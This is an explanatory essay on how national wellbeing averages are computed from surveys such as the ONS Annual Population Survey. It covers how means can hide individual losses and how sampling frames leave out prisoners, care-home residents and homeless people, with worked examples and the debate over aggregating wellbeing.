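# Who national wellbeing averages leave out: means, sampling frames and hidden groups

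## What a national wellbeing figure counts

National wellbeing statistics describe how the people of a country rate their own lives. A survey asks a sample of adults for scores, usually from 0 to 10, and statisticians calculate the average or the share of people scoring above or below a threshold. Governments publish the results beside older measures such as gross domestic product (GDP), reasoning that output per head leaves out much of what people care about. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) began its national wellbeing programme in November 2010 with a public debate that drew over 34,000 responses, according to its *UK Measures of National Well-being framework user guide* (2026). The ONS has asked the public the same four wellbeing questions since April 2011.

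Wellbeing figures also have practical uses. The Green Book, HM Treasury's manual for weighing the costs and benefits of public projects, has a supplement on wellbeing, and officials can use local figures to decide which areas or groups need help most. People missing from the figures may therefore lose out.

ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) gives the newest UK results, for January to March 2026. Mean life satisfaction was 7.5 out of 10, and 5.0% of adults reported low satisfaction. Calculating that mean takes several steps, and most of them leave some people out.

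### From question to headline

The first of the four questions is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" A person's life satisfaction score is their answer, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The other three ask how worthwhile people feel the things they do in life are, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. In its user guide, ONS advises against adding the four answers together because each measures something different. The four questions take about a minute and a half. Interviewers ask them before the questions on work because someone who has just talked about losing a job may score their life differently.

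ONS publishes the answers as a mean and in bands, which for life satisfaction are low (0 to 4), medium (5 to 6), high (7 to 8) and very high (9 to 10). Anxiety has its own bands because a high score there means worse wellbeing. ONS set the bands after interviewing people about how they picked their number and what they thought of as a high or a low one. A low scorer is someone who answers 0 to 4, and the share of people who score below a fixed line is a threshold headcount. According to *Personal well-being in the UK QMI* (2025), ONS's report on the quality and methods of these statistics, the mean gives a summary and the bands give an indication of inequality.

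Both forms are in use. The share of low scorers is the official headline measure of life satisfaction, one of seven quarterly measures that ONS introduced in February 2026. ONS still uses the mean for much of its analysis. It reports the mean for each local authority, and the first issue of its quarterly bulletin charted mean life satisfaction against GDP per head. The two moved broadly together before the pandemic, but only GDP per head has since recovered.

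The same answers can look worse by the mean than by the share of low scorers, or the reverse. Between early 2019 and early 2026 the UK mean fell from 7.7 to 7.5, a statistically significant drop, while the share of low scorers stayed about the same. The most likely explanation is that people above the low-score threshold gave lower scores, such as 7 instead of 8, but the two figures alone can't confirm this. If all the low scorers, 5% of adults, had gone from 4 to 0, the mean would also have fallen by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, with no change in the share of low scorers.

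The *UK Wellbeing Report Summary 2026* (2026), from the World Wellbeing Movement, an organisation that promotes wellbeing as a policy goal, gives yearly means of 7.71 for 2019, 7.39 for 2021 and 7.51 for 2025. It calls the 0.2-point fall since 2019 quite substantial and compares it with the average drop of 0.7 points that goes with becoming widowed or unemployed. The comparison helps convey the size of the fall, but it doesn't show how the loss was distributed. The mean drops by 0.2 if one adult in five loses a single point, if about 29% of adults lose 0.7 points each, or if 4% lose five points each.

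### From population to respondents

The target population of a statistic is everyone it is meant to describe. Most readers would assume that a national wellbeing figure describes all adults in the country. ONS cannot interview them all, so it interviews a sample, mainly through the Annual Population Survey (APS). This large household survey combines interviews from the UK's Labour Force Survey with some of its own.

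A survey draws its sample from a sampling frame, a list or rule that determines who can be chosen. For most of Great Britain, the Labour Force Survey uses the Postcode Address File, the Royal Mail's database of addresses that receive mail (ONS, 2025). ONS leaves out addresses that get a lot of post each day, to exclude businesses. It samples from telephone directories in the far north of Scotland, where scattered homes make visits too expensive, and from a separate address register in Northern Ireland. The coverage gap is the part of the target population that the frame leaves out. In the UK, it includes most people who live in communal establishments such as care homes.

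The survey samples addresses, so it also needs a rule about who lives at each one. ONS counts people who regard the address as their main one, and people who have lived there for more than six months even if they regard another address as their main one. Anyone away for more than six months stops counting as a resident. This rule, like the address list, can leave people out. A woman who has spent seven months in hospital is no longer counted in the household at her own address, even though the address is on the list and an interviewer may well visit it.

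Since October 2023 ONS has drawn about 25,800 postcode addresses from the frame each quarter, working through it in geographical order so that every region gets its share. The Labour Force Survey is a panel survey, which interviews the same people five times at intervals of 13 weeks. To build a year of the APS, ONS combines the first and fifth interviews from four successive quarters, which never include the same household twice, and adds extra local samples. The resulting dataset covered about 80,000 households and 175,000 people in the year to September 2025 (ONS, 2026).

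The respondents are the people from whom the survey gets an answer. Nonresponse is the failure to get one from somebody in the sample, and attrition is the loss of people from a panel as the interviews go on. Neither is a small matter in the UK, where ONS reports that about a quarter of eligible households took part in the Labour Force Survey in early 2026. Problems with response led ONS to reclassify its wellbeing estimates in October 2024 from accredited official statistics to "official statistics in development". (The notice for ONS's *Quarterly personal well-being statistics, May 2026* (2026) nevertheless labels them accredited, so their present standing is unclear.)

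Another loss affects only questions about feelings. When somebody in a household is out or unable to talk, the Labour Force Survey accepts a proxy report, an answer given by another person on their behalf. A husband can say whether his wife has a job, but ONS does not let him say how satisfied she is with her life. The annual dataset that ONS described in January 2025 covered around 145,000 people, but only about 90,000 had valid wellbeing answers. ONS attributes the difference to the ban on proxies, though some of the other 55,000 will have been children, since the questions are for adults. Only about 1% of those asked leave a given wellbeing question blank, so nearly all the loss happens before an interviewer can ask.

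A single quarter's figure rests on fewer people again, roughly 20,000.

Weighting is the statisticians' repair for some of this. It means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population totals. The method at ONS is calibration: the weights of all the 18-year-old men in the data, for example, must add up to the number of eligible 18-year-old men in the UK. For the wellbeing figures ONS matches totals for region, age and sex, for local authority, for country of birth, and for housing tenure, that is, whether people rent or own. It added tenure after the pandemic forced interviewers onto the telephone and fewer renters took part. If $s_i$ is the score of respondent $i$ and $w_i$ their weight, the published mean is

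$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and the threshold headcount is the same fraction with $s_i$ replaced by 1 for low scorers and 0 for everybody else.

Suppose a district has 50 homeowners and 50 renters, and a survey gets responses from eight owners, who average 8, and two renters, who average 6. The unweighted mean is 7.6. With weights, each owner who responded represents 6.25 people and each renter represents 25, so the mean is 7.0. The weighted mean represents the district more fairly because half its residents rent.

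The weighted mean is fairer only if the two renters who answered resemble the 48 who didn't. If those 48 would have averaged 4, and the owners who didn't answer were like those who did, the true mean for the district is about 6.0. Weighting corrects only for characteristics that ONS has totals for, so it would miss any tendency for unhappy renters to respond less often than other renters of the same age in the same town.

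### Counted and cancelled, or never counted

A national wellbeing figure can fail to show that a person's life has got worse for two reasons. The survey may include them, but other people's gains offset their decline. Or it may not count them at all, because the sampling frame omits them, they don't respond, or somebody else would have to answer for them.

A hypothetical town has 1,000 adults. In private households, 980 of them have a mean life satisfaction score of 7.5. The other 20 live in care homes, prisons or hostels, or on the street. In this simplified example, the survey covers every private household and all 980 adults answer for themselves, so the published mean is exactly 7.5.

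Now one of the 980 loses her husband, and her score falls from 8 to 3. In the same year, five of her neighbours go from 7 to 8. The scores still add up to 7,350, so the mean is still 7.5. Her loss is included in the mean, but her neighbours' gains offset it. Even if their scores had not changed, the mean would have fallen by only 5/980, or about 0.005, which is too small to show in a figure with one decimal place. Her score is still in the data, though, and an analyst who counted low scorers instead of averaging would find one more than last year.

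The 20 outside private households are in a different position. Suppose that they average 4 and that a bad winter takes them down to 1. The published mean does not move by even the thousandth part of a point, and neither does the count of low scorers, since the survey holds no answers from them. Write $u$ for their average. The mean for the whole town is then

$$0.98 \times 7.5 + 0.02 \times u = 7.35 + 0.02u$$

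which goes from 7.43 to 7.37 over that winter. Both round to 7.4. So bringing these people into the survey would correct the level of the figure a little, from 7.5 to 7.4, and a collapse in their lives would still be invisible in a rounded average. They would have moved from being uncounted to being counted and swamped.

It therefore helps to keep the two problems separate. Analysing the existing answers differently, such as with a headcount, a measure of inequality or a breakdown by group, can reveal the widow's answer. It can't reveal anything about the 20 until somebody surveys them, and even then the choice of statistic determines whether anyone notices their answers.

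In practice, the line between being counted and being left out blurs. If a renter refuses the interview, the survey's weights make another renter's answer stand in for hers. The published total then counts her in the population but contains nothing about her own wellbeing.

### What a mean takes for granted

Treating an average as an amount of wellbeing requires two assumptions beyond the arithmetic. Both are needed to say that the neighbours' gains offset the widow's loss.

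One assumption is that scores can be compared between people. If one resident is sparing with praise and gives a 6 to a life that her neighbour would give an 8, the same number describes different lives. How much comparability is needed depends on the claim. Saying that five one-point gains balance a five-point loss requires a point to be worth the same amount to everybody. Saying that the widow at 3 is worse off than a neighbour at 7 also requires a given score to represent a similar level of wellbeing for both of them.

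The other assumption is that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in wellbeing, so that going from 2 to 3 is as much of an improvement as going from 8 to 9. Some researchers doubt this. ONS says it uses an 11-point scale because it allows finer distinctions than a 7-point scale, keeps the four questions consistent, and is also used in surveys abroad. These are good practical reasons, but they don't show whether the steps are equal. A threshold headcount doesn't need equal steps, because it depends only on which side of the line each score falls. It does still need a 4 to mean roughly the same thing from one person to the next.

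Personal scoring habits may do little harm to comparisons of the mean over time, provided the mix of stern and generous scorers stays the same from year to year. In the town, a resident who always answers a point too low lowers this year's mean and last year's equally. This defence of the mean does not cover changes in how people answer.

One such change happened in the UK, where the telephone's share of ONS wellbeing interviews rose from 54.1% in the year to March 2020 to 99.8% in the year after. ONS tests found that people give more positive answers by telephone than face to face, so the switch alone should have raised the mean. Instead, the mean fell to 7.3 in early 2021. ONS adjusted for the switch where it could, so the size of any remaining effect is uncertain, but it would have made the pandemic's harm to wellbeing look smaller than it was.

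## How an average can rise while some lives get much worse

The gains of the widow's neighbours could offset her loss because a mean depends only on the total of the scores, not on who gains, who loses or how low the loser ends up. Anyone who treats a higher mean as better therefore accepts that enough small gains can outweigh any loss.

### The arithmetic of offsetting

The 980 adults in the hypothetical town's private households have a mean score of 7.5. Suppose ten of them fall from 7 to 2 and the other 970 gain 0.1 each. The losses total 50 points and the gains total 97, so the mean rises by 47/980, or about 0.05.

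Nobody can answer 7.1 in a survey that takes whole numbers. But if 97 of 970 people go up by one point each and the other 873 stay where they are, the mean rises by 0.1, the same as if everyone had gone up by 0.1.

Statisticians do report changes as small as 0.05. ONS found that UK mean life satisfaction fell from 7.71 to 7.66 between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019, and described this as the first significant year-on-year fall since it began measuring in 2011. A rise as large as the town's would be comparably good news.

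More generally, let a share $p$ of the population lose $L$ points each while everybody else gains $g$ points each. The mean changes by

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,g - pL$$

which is positive whenever

$$g > \frac{pL}{1-p}$$

For the town, $p$ is 10/980 and $L$ is 5, so the mean rises if the others gain more than about 0.052 points on average. For a given loss per person, the smaller the group that loses, the less everyone else needs to gain to offset it. If 1% of people suffered the largest fall the scale allows, from 10 to 0, the other 99% would need to gain only about 0.1 points each. If 10% of people lost five points, the others would need to gain about 0.56 each.

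One per cent is a realistic size for such a group. ONS estimated that about 1% of people in the UK, over half a million, gave poor ratings on all four wellbeing questions between 2014 and 2016. Of these, 58.0% rated their health as bad or very bad, compared with 6.0% of everyone else, so a decline in health services could hurt many of them in the same year. If all of them had fallen from 4 to 0 on life satisfaction, the mean would have dropped by 0.04 points. A one-point gain for about 4% of everyone else would have offset that.

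### What the median and the lower percentiles show

The median is the score of the person in the middle when everyone lines up from lowest to highest. Percentiles are the scores at other places in the line, so the 5th percentile is the score of the person 5% of the way up. To compare these with the mean, here is a full set of scores for the town, with a starting mean of 7.5, before and after ten people fall from 7 to 2 and 97 rise from 8 to 9.

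| Score | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 140 | 140 |
| 7 | 250 | 240 |
| 8 | 350 | 253 |
| 9 | 200 | 297 |

The median is 8 in both years. It shows no improvement, which is arguably better than the mean's rise, but it doesn't reveal the harm either. It would still be 8 even if all 430 people who began at 7 or below had dropped to 0, whereas the mean would have fallen from 7.5 to 4.7.

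The 10th percentile, the score of the 98th person from the bottom, stays at 6. The 5th percentile, the score of the 49th person, falls from 6 to 4, and the tenth-lowest score falls from 4 to 2. So lower percentiles can show the loss if the analyst picks one low enough.

Low percentiles are erratic, though. The 5th percentile dropped from 6 to 4, although nobody in the town did. It dropped because ten people fell to places below the 49th, which moved others further along the line. Had only five people fallen, the 49th person would still be at 6 and the tenth at 4, so neither percentile would have changed. And if ten of the people already at 4 had fallen to 0 instead, the 5th percentile would have stayed at 6, because it depends on how many people are below a given score, not how far below it they are.

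A small change in the share of low scorers can move the UK's 5th percentile by a whole point. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026) reports that 4.9% of adults scored 4 or below in October to December 2025, which puts the 5th percentile at 5. If that share rose by just 0.2 percentage points, the 5th percentile would drop to 4.

### Why two surveys cannot identify the losers

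Even the full table of scores shows only how many people gave each answer in a given year. Suppose that the next year ten people in the town fall from 8 to 4, while ten others rise from 4 to 8. Every row of the table stays the same, and so do the mean, the median, every other percentile and the number of low scorers. An analyst with only the two tables could not tell whether the 40 people at 4 were the same 40 as before, 40 different people or some mixture.

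Two tables can sometimes show the minimum number of people who got worse. Nobody in the town scored 2 at first, and ten people did a year later. If the tables cover the same 980 people, at least ten of them must have got worse, but a change in who was counted could produce the same pattern. The tables also don't show what those ten people scored before. They might have fallen from 7, or from 4 while others moved to 4 and replaced them.

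Most national figures compare different samples of people from one period to the next. In its bulletin for the year to June 2017, ONS acknowledged that its figures might not show sudden or individual changes in wellbeing because they covered whole countries over a whole year. That year included several terror attacks and the aftermath of the EU referendum. An analyst could track some individual changes in the UK survey by matching answers from a household's first and fifth interviews, which are a year apart, but the published means and bands aren't based on matched answers. Finding out whose wellbeing fell requires a panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, though some drop out over time.

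### A real series

The closest UK parallel to the town is the year to September 2017. Mean life satisfaction rose slightly from the year before, to 7.7, and ONS found no significant change in the share of low scorers. The gain seems to have come from a higher proportion of people answering 9 or 10, an increase ONS reported in its bulletin for the year to June 2017, which covers nine of the same months. Silvia Manclossi, who led the quality of life team at ONS, said in the September bulletin that her team had "seen inequalities emerging within the data".

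It is a fairly weak case. The share of low scorers may have changed even though ONS reported "no significant change". ONS calls a change significant only if the confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with each year's sample, do not overlap. A small fall in the number of low scorers could easily fail this demanding test. The rise in the mean is also fragile. Three months later, ONS compared calendar year 2017 with 2016 and found no overall change in mean life satisfaction. Its later quarterly series shows no significant change between early 2015 and the decline in 2019.

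Over a longer period, wellbeing improved at the bottom too. Fewer people gave low scores in the year to September 2017 than five years earlier. For happiness, ONS reported that the share answering 0 to 4 fell from 10.7% to 8.8% between the financial years ending 2012 and 2016, as the mean rose. The gains may still have been uneven. Blue and Green Tomorrow, a news site, reported that in the year to March 2015 the falls in low wellbeing were small compared with the growth in the highest ratings. The UK record therefore offers one twelve-month comparison in which the mean rose with no detectable improvement at the bottom, but it doesn't show that anybody's life got much worse.

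Germany had a larger rise. Renz (2025), in *Deutsches Glücksparadoxon*, reports that mean life satisfaction there rose from 6.59 in 2021 to 7.11 in 2024. The mean rose for men and for women and in all three age groups, by 0.82 points among people aged 16 to 24 and by 0.27 among those aged 65 and over. These group figures are also averages, and Renz does not report the share of low scorers, so some people in each group could have become less satisfied without the figures showing it. For 2025, ZWP online's *Glücksatlas 2025* (2025) gives a mean of 7.09 and calls it slightly up on the year, although it is lower than Renz's 7.11 for 2024. It also reports that satisfaction with income fell, mostly among people on lower incomes. This may indicate that some of them became less satisfied with their lives, but satisfaction with income can fall without life satisfaction falling.

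The most dramatic divergence is global rather than national. Gallup polls ask people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. According to Gallup's *The Global Rise of Unhappiness*, the share answering 0 rose from 1.6% in 2006 to 7.6% in 2021, while the share answering 10 rose from 3.4% to 7.4%. The bottom fifth's average fell from 2.5 to 1.2, and the top fifth's rose from 8.3 to 8.9. Gallup gives no overall mean alongside these figures, but the bottom fifth's fall would lower it by 0.26 points and the top fifth's rise would add 0.12. An average gain of about 0.23 points among the people in between would have kept the mean level. The bottom fifth in 2021 may not be the same people as in 2006, so these figures don't show whose lives got much worse.

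### Is offsetting acceptable?

So far this is only arithmetic, and some offsetting is surely fine. A new railway makes life worse for a few households beside the track and saves a great many passengers a few minutes a day, and most people don't think that alone condemns it. The case for treating a higher mean as an improvement runs like this:

1. A point of life satisfaction is the same amount of wellbeing for everybody, everywhere on the scale.
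2. A gain of a given size is equally good whoever gets it.
3. Gains and losses to different people add up, so the outcome with the higher total is better.
4. Other things being equal, people ought to bring about the better outcome.

In a population of fixed size, a higher total means a higher mean. On this reasoning, the town had a good year, and a council that could choose such a year should do so. The reasoning assumes that a unit of wellbeing is the same size for everyone, which is open to doubt, and that it makes no difference who gains, which prioritarians reject. Someone could accept both assumptions and still object to adding up wellbeing across different people.

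The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a reason to refuse in *What We Owe to Each Other*, using a case that Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match won't be over for another hour, and his injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. Should they wait until the match ends?

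If waiting lowers Jones's wellbeing by an amount $A$, and the interruption would lower each of $n$ viewers' wellbeing by an amount $b$, then waiting produces the higher total whenever $nb > A$. This is the same inequality as in the town example, but with one loser. However terrible the shocks are, a large enough audience makes waiting produce the higher total. If $b$ is a millionth of $A$, two million viewers are enough. Politika, a French social science site, presents this as how a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce, would reason about the case.

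Scanlon thinks Jones should be rescued at once, however many people are watching. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is roughly wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and people object on their own behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* names utilitarianism as the theory's main rival among impartial accounts of morality. Jones's objection to an hour of agony is far stronger than any viewer's objection to missing fifteen minutes of football, and the viewers may not combine their objections.

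Bertram, blogging during the 2006 World Cup, doubts that most people would agree. He may be half joking, and he cites no evidence, but the doubt matters because the example depends on the reader's reaction to it. Politika pairs the example with a case that raises a more serious difficulty, in which a rescuer can save either two people or one. Most people would save the two, which looks like adding up complaints. Contractualists can reply that all three people have equally serious complaints, so one person in the pair balances the person on her own, and a rescuer who ignored the other would treat her life as if it made no difference. This reasoning doesn't extend to the viewers, because none of them has a complaint serious enough to balance Jones's.

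Risk is a harder problem for people who hold that no amount of viewing pleasure can justify one person's agony. A broadcaster that shows enough matches will eventually injure a technician, so on this view perhaps it should never have built the transmitter. The usual answer is that each technician accepted only a tiny risk, in return for wages and a world with television in it. But the same reasoning may justify leaving Jones, an injured technician, in agony until the match ends, since he might have accepted a tiny risk of that before the accident. If people may object only to their chances and not to what actually happens to them, small benefits to many people can again outweigh one person's agony in many cases.

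Defenders of adding can also argue step by step. An hour of agony for one person seems less bad than an hour of very slightly milder pain for a thousand people, and that seems less bad than slightly milder pain still for a million. After enough steps, each person in an enormous audience feels only the irritation of a missed goal. If each stage is worse than the one before, all that irritation is worse than the agony. Anyone who would rescue Jones has to reject one of the steps or deny that a series of worse outcomes must end in one worse than the first. They can reasonably reply that they are surer about Jones than about any of the steps, because nobody has reliable intuitions about numbers that large.

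One can also accept adding up people's gains and losses and still rescue Jones, by denying that people must always bring about the better outcome. The total would then fairly describe how things went but would be a poor guide to what the rescuers owe him. A compromise closer to the statistics allows smaller claims to add up only when each is reasonably close in size to the loss on the other side. A gain of 0.1 would presumably be too small to count against a loss of five points, while a gain of a whole point might not be. On that view, it matters a good deal whether 970 people in the town gained a tenth of a point each or 97 gained a full point, even though the mean is the same in both cases.

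## People outside the sampling frame

The average combines small gains for 970 people with large losses for ten, but it omits the town's other 20 adults, who live in care homes, prisons or hostels or on the street. They make up the coverage gap because the sampling frame leaves them out.

Roy Carr-Hill's *Missing Millions and Measuring Progress towards the Millennium Development Goals* lists six groups that household surveys leave out. Survey rules usually exclude homeless people, people in institutions, and nomads and others who move about. In practice, surveys also tend to miss people whom interviewers have trouble finding: those in fragmented or shared households, in urban slums, and in areas too dangerous to visit.

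Many survey organisations take their sampling frame from the last census, so they cannot select anyone it missed. Census takers in some countries leave out the servants in rich households, and some governments have left out whole groups for political reasons. People living illegally in a slum may be wary of an interviewer, and many will have moved by the time a survey uses the census list. Where a household has no clear head or boundary, an interviewer may not be able to tell who belongs to it.

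Carr-Hill thinks these six groups are about the best practical definition of the "poorest of the poor". That is a slight overstatement, because they include people living in institutions such as barracks, religious orders and school dormitories, and he accepts that some nomads own a lot.

### The written rules of three surveys

The table compares the rules of the UK's Annual Population Survey, as ONS describes them, with those of two international surveys. EU-SILC provides the European Union's life satisfaction figures, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, sets its common rules. Gallup (2025) describes the rules for its World Poll, which covers more than 150 countries and areas.

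| Survey | People left out | Places left out |
|---|---|---|
| Annual Population Survey | People in communal establishments or other non-household situations | None named |
| EU-SILC | People in collective households and institutions, with some exceptions | Small areas with up to 2% of a country's population |
| Gallup World Poll | Soldiers, people in institutions and other group quarters, homeless people, nomads | Some areas that are unsafe, thinly populated, or accessible only on foot, by animal or by small boat |

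*European Union Statistics on Income and Living Conditions (EU-SILC)*, an overview from the German social science institute GESIS, names France's overseas departments, the Isles of Scilly and Scotland north of the Caledonian Canal among the places left out. Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* (2019) reports that the 2006 poll in Botswana left out remote cattle posts with less than 1% of the population.

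A sampling frame can also shrink temporarily. In 2020 Gallup interviewed only by telephone because of the pandemic, so it left out people without a phone in countries where it had previously interviewed face to face. It returned to face-to-face interviews in most of those countries in 2022.

Gallup says its World Poll represents more than 98% of the world's adults. That figure seems to be the share of adults who live in the countries it surveys. A homeless woman in Delhi would be part of the 98%, even though the poll could never select her.

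Eurostat excludes people in institutions from EU-SILC's target population, so by its own definition their absence is not a coverage gap. ONS likewise claims a representative sample only of people in private households. Both descriptions are accurate, but few people who read that 5% of UK adults have low life satisfaction will know that "adults" excludes prisoners.

Weighting can't supply the missing answers of people outside the sampling frame. If ONS included care-home residents in its population totals, the answers of an 85-year-old living in her own home would just count for more.

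### How many people are missing

In rich countries, only a small share of people live outside households. Chávez Villegas and Samman (2015), in *Exclusion in household surveys*, report a share of 3% for the US at the 2000 census and cite a figure of 2% for the UK from a 1995 paper. Both figures are old, and the share varies with a person's age. Across several European countries, between 1% and 7% of people aged 65 and over were in institutional care in 2009.

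Counts of homeless people depend heavily on how homelessness is defined. Bangladesh counted about 32,000 in 1999, or 0.02% of its population, using a definition limited to people with no dwelling at all. Egypt's 1996 census counted 8.1 million, or 12.4%, because it included people living in shacks, on rooftops and in cemeteries.

Carr-Hill (2013), in *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress*, estimates that survey frames miss 250 million people worldwide. In his article on the development goals, he applies the same approach to Central Asia and itemises a worldwide total for around 2010.

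| Group | Lower estimate (millions) | Upper estimate (millions) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slum residents | 82.8 | 175.6 | Frames miss between a tenth and a fifth |
| Refugees, displaced and stateless people | 36.5 | 73.0 | The UN's count, doubled in the upper estimate to allow for unofficial refugees |
| Nomads and pastoralists | 21.8 | 43.5 | Frames miss between a tenth and a fifth |
| Hospital patients | 20.0 | 20.0 | One for each hospital bed |
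| Prisoners | 10.0 | 10.0 | Frames miss all of them |
| Total | 171.1 | 322.1 | |

The midpoint is 247 million, which may be where the 250 million comes from.

The higher figure of 300 to 350 million is also Carr-Hill's. It adds an allowance to his itemised total for people in fragmented households or insecure areas, whose numbers he calls large but unknown. The itemised total also has no entry for homeless people, but he thinks most of them come from slums and would be counted twice if they had their own entry. Chávez Villegas and Samman repeat the 300 to 350 million and cite his 2013 article for it, so theirs is not a separate estimate.

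Both figures are rough, and the evidence probably doesn't support anything more precise than "a few hundred million". Slum residents make up about half of the itemised total, and the assumption about how many of them are missing rests partly on informal conversations with census officials. Estimates of the world's nomadic population range from 22.7 million, in a source from the 1980s, to the 217.5 million that Carr-Hill uses. He also leaves soldiers out of the worldwide total, although he counts two-thirds of Central Asia's soldiers as poor and missing. Treating the world's 92 million soldiers and reservists the same way would add about 61 million.

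### What the gap does to a mean and to a headcount

Let $e$ be the share of the target population outside the frame, $\bar{s}_{in}$ the mean score of people inside it and $\bar{s}_{out}$ the mean score of people outside it. Even a perfect survey of everyone in the frame gives $\bar{s}_{in}$, so its error is

$$\bar{s}_{in} - \left[(1-e)\,\bar{s}_{in} + e\,\bar{s}_{out}\right] = e\,(\bar{s}_{in} - \bar{s}_{out})$$

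The error is large only if many people are missing and their scores differ greatly from everyone else's. The town's 20 missing adults average 4, so the error is only 0.02 × (7.5 − 4) = 0.07.

The effect on a headcount can be much larger. To match the UK's 5%, suppose 49 of the 980 adults in households are low scorers, instead of the 40 in the earlier table. Of the 20 adults outside households, suppose twelve answer 5, four answer 3 and four answer 2. They average 4, and eight of them are low scorers. The survey can then find only 49 of the town's 57 low scorers, so it misses 14% of them. Its estimate of their share of adults is 5.0%, while the true share is 5.7%.

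An analyst who knew nothing about the 20 could still put limits on the error. Their average has to be between 0 and 10, so the town's true mean is between 7.35 and 7.55. The number of low scorers is much less certain and could be anywhere from 49 to 69.

The error from leaving people out of the frame cancels out of comparisons over time if their share of the population and the difference between their mean and that of people in the frame both stay the same. It doesn't cancel if their share is growing.

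### American prisons and the jobless rate

Between 1980 and 2000, the number of black American men aged 22 to 30 in prison or jail rose from 110,000 to 285,000. In *Incarceration and Invisible Inequality* (2004), the sociologist Bruce Western worked out how this affected job statistics, which come from the Current Population Survey. The survey covers only households, so it leaves out inmates.

Western used a jobless rate, the share of all men without a job, whether or not they are looking for one. He calculated it in two ways for men aged 22 to 30:

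1. For the conventional rate, he took the men in the household survey and added soldiers, whom he counted as employed.
2. For the adjusted rate, he also added prison and jail inmates, whom he counted as jobless. He estimated their numbers and characteristics from prison records and government surveys of inmates.

In 2000, the conventional jobless rate among young black men who had never been to college was 29.9%. Including inmates raised it to 42.1%. The rate rose by fewer percentage points for other young men without college, from 11.7% to 14.7% for white men and from 10.2% to 15.3% for Hispanic men. For young black men who had dropped out of high school, the rate including inmates was 65%.

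These figures also reveal how many men were missing. Since every inmate counts as jobless, the share in prison or jail has to satisfy

$$29.9\,(1-e) + 100\,e = 42.1$$

which gives $e \approx 0.17$. So about one in six young black men without college was behind bars, while only 3% of the whole US population lived outside households.

Leaving out inmates also hid most of the rise in joblessness among young black men. Across all levels of education, their conventional jobless rate rose only from 22.9% to 23.7% between 1980 and 2000, while the rate adjusted to include inmates rose from 26.7% to 32.4%. National unemployment fell from 7.5% to 4.0% between 1992 and 2000, and newspapers reported that the boom was helping young black men find work. In the household survey, joblessness among those without college did tend to fall when national unemployment fell, but it tended to rise when inmates were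 included.

Western's wage figures depend on more guesswork, because he had to estimate what inmates and other jobless men would have earned. For inmates he used their pay before they went to prison, and for other jobless men he used 60% of the pay of workers of the same age and education. In the household survey, young white men's lead over young black men in hourly pay shrank from about 25% in 1985 to 16% in 1999. With jobless men and inmates included, it shrank only from 37% to 35%.

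Western accepts that the official employment figures were never meant to cover prisoners, but replies that people use them to judge how the whole population is doing. He doesn't count prison work as employment because minimum wage law doesn't apply to it and inmates can't leave for another job. His adjusted rate can't show how many imprisoned men would have had jobs if they had been free. About a third of inmates weren't working when they entered prison or jail.

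Western could correct the jobless rate without new interviews because his definition counts men in prison as jobless. Correcting a life satisfaction figure would require asking prisoners how satisfied they are with their lives, because prison records don't show this.

### How people outside households rate their lives

Researchers haven't often asked homeless people about their happiness. *Special public*, a listing in the World Database of Happiness research archive, lists only four studies of homeless people, and one of those is limited to people with HIV in San Francisco.

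One of the four, *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness* (Biswas-Diener and Diener, 2006), compares 186 people interviewed in three places. They were living on the pavements of Calcutta, homeless in Fresno, California, or living in Dignity Village, a self-governing tent camp in Portland, Oregon. The study used the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which adds up five answers from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35 and 20 is neutral. The last column below converts these totals linearly to a scale from 0 to 10, but this is only a rough guide because the questions differ from the one ONS asks.

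| Place | People interviewed | Average monthly income | Life satisfaction (5 to 35) | Converted (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcutta | 67 | $24 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Portland | 41 | $270 | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| Fresno | 78 | $358 | 14.1 | 3.0 |

The homeless people in Calcutta had by far the least money but were the most satisfied. Biswas-Diener and Diener think the most likely reason is that they had more company. Homeless people there often stay together as families, while many in the US had lost touch with their families. The Calcutta group was much more satisfied with family and social life, and those who shared their stretch of pavement with more people tended to be more satisfied with their lives.

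People in all three places reported feeling worry more often than joy, and the Calcutta group was very dissatisfied with its housing. Biswas-Diener and Diener suggest that one reason all three groups were fairly satisfied with their food may be that people judge by what they have come to expect. If people judge their lives as a whole this way, a score of 5.7 from someone living on a Calcutta pavement may describe a worse life than the same score from someone living in a house.

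The samples are also small and not random. An assistant recruited people in Calcutta by word of mouth, at one railway platform and on one footpath. In Fresno, Biswas-Diener found most of his interviewees at a charity that served free meals, so he probably missed the most isolated people. The study has no comparison group of people with homes. It is good evidence that homeless people's scores vary widely, but it does not reliably show what a national survey would find if it included them.

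Money and health are easier to document than life satisfaction for people in institutions. Chávez Villegas and Samman cite a Belgian study in which pensioners in institutions received, on average, 148 euros less in pension than other pensioners. The Calcutta results are a reason not to guess anyone's life satisfaction from figures like these. A prisoner may be far less satisfied than his income suggests, and a care-home resident who has good company may be more satisfied than one would expect from her health. Some residents can't answer for themselves, so even a survey that visited every care home would have gaps.

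If people outside the frame were as satisfied as everyone else, leaving them out wouldn't bias the mean. If they were more satisfied, the published mean would be too low.

### Is the gap too small to matter?

Leaving these people out probably makes little difference to the national mean in a rich country. An error as large as the town's would be about a third of the fall in the UK mean since 2019, and no government would change a policy because of it.

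But the gap can matter a good deal when people use these surveys to find out who is doing badly. It hides 14% of the town's low scorers, and it hid one in six young black American men without college. In *Non-Household Populations*, Carr-Hill (2015) estimates that survey frames miss about half a million of the UK's poorest people. He argues that their absence affects the formulas that divide health and social care money between areas.

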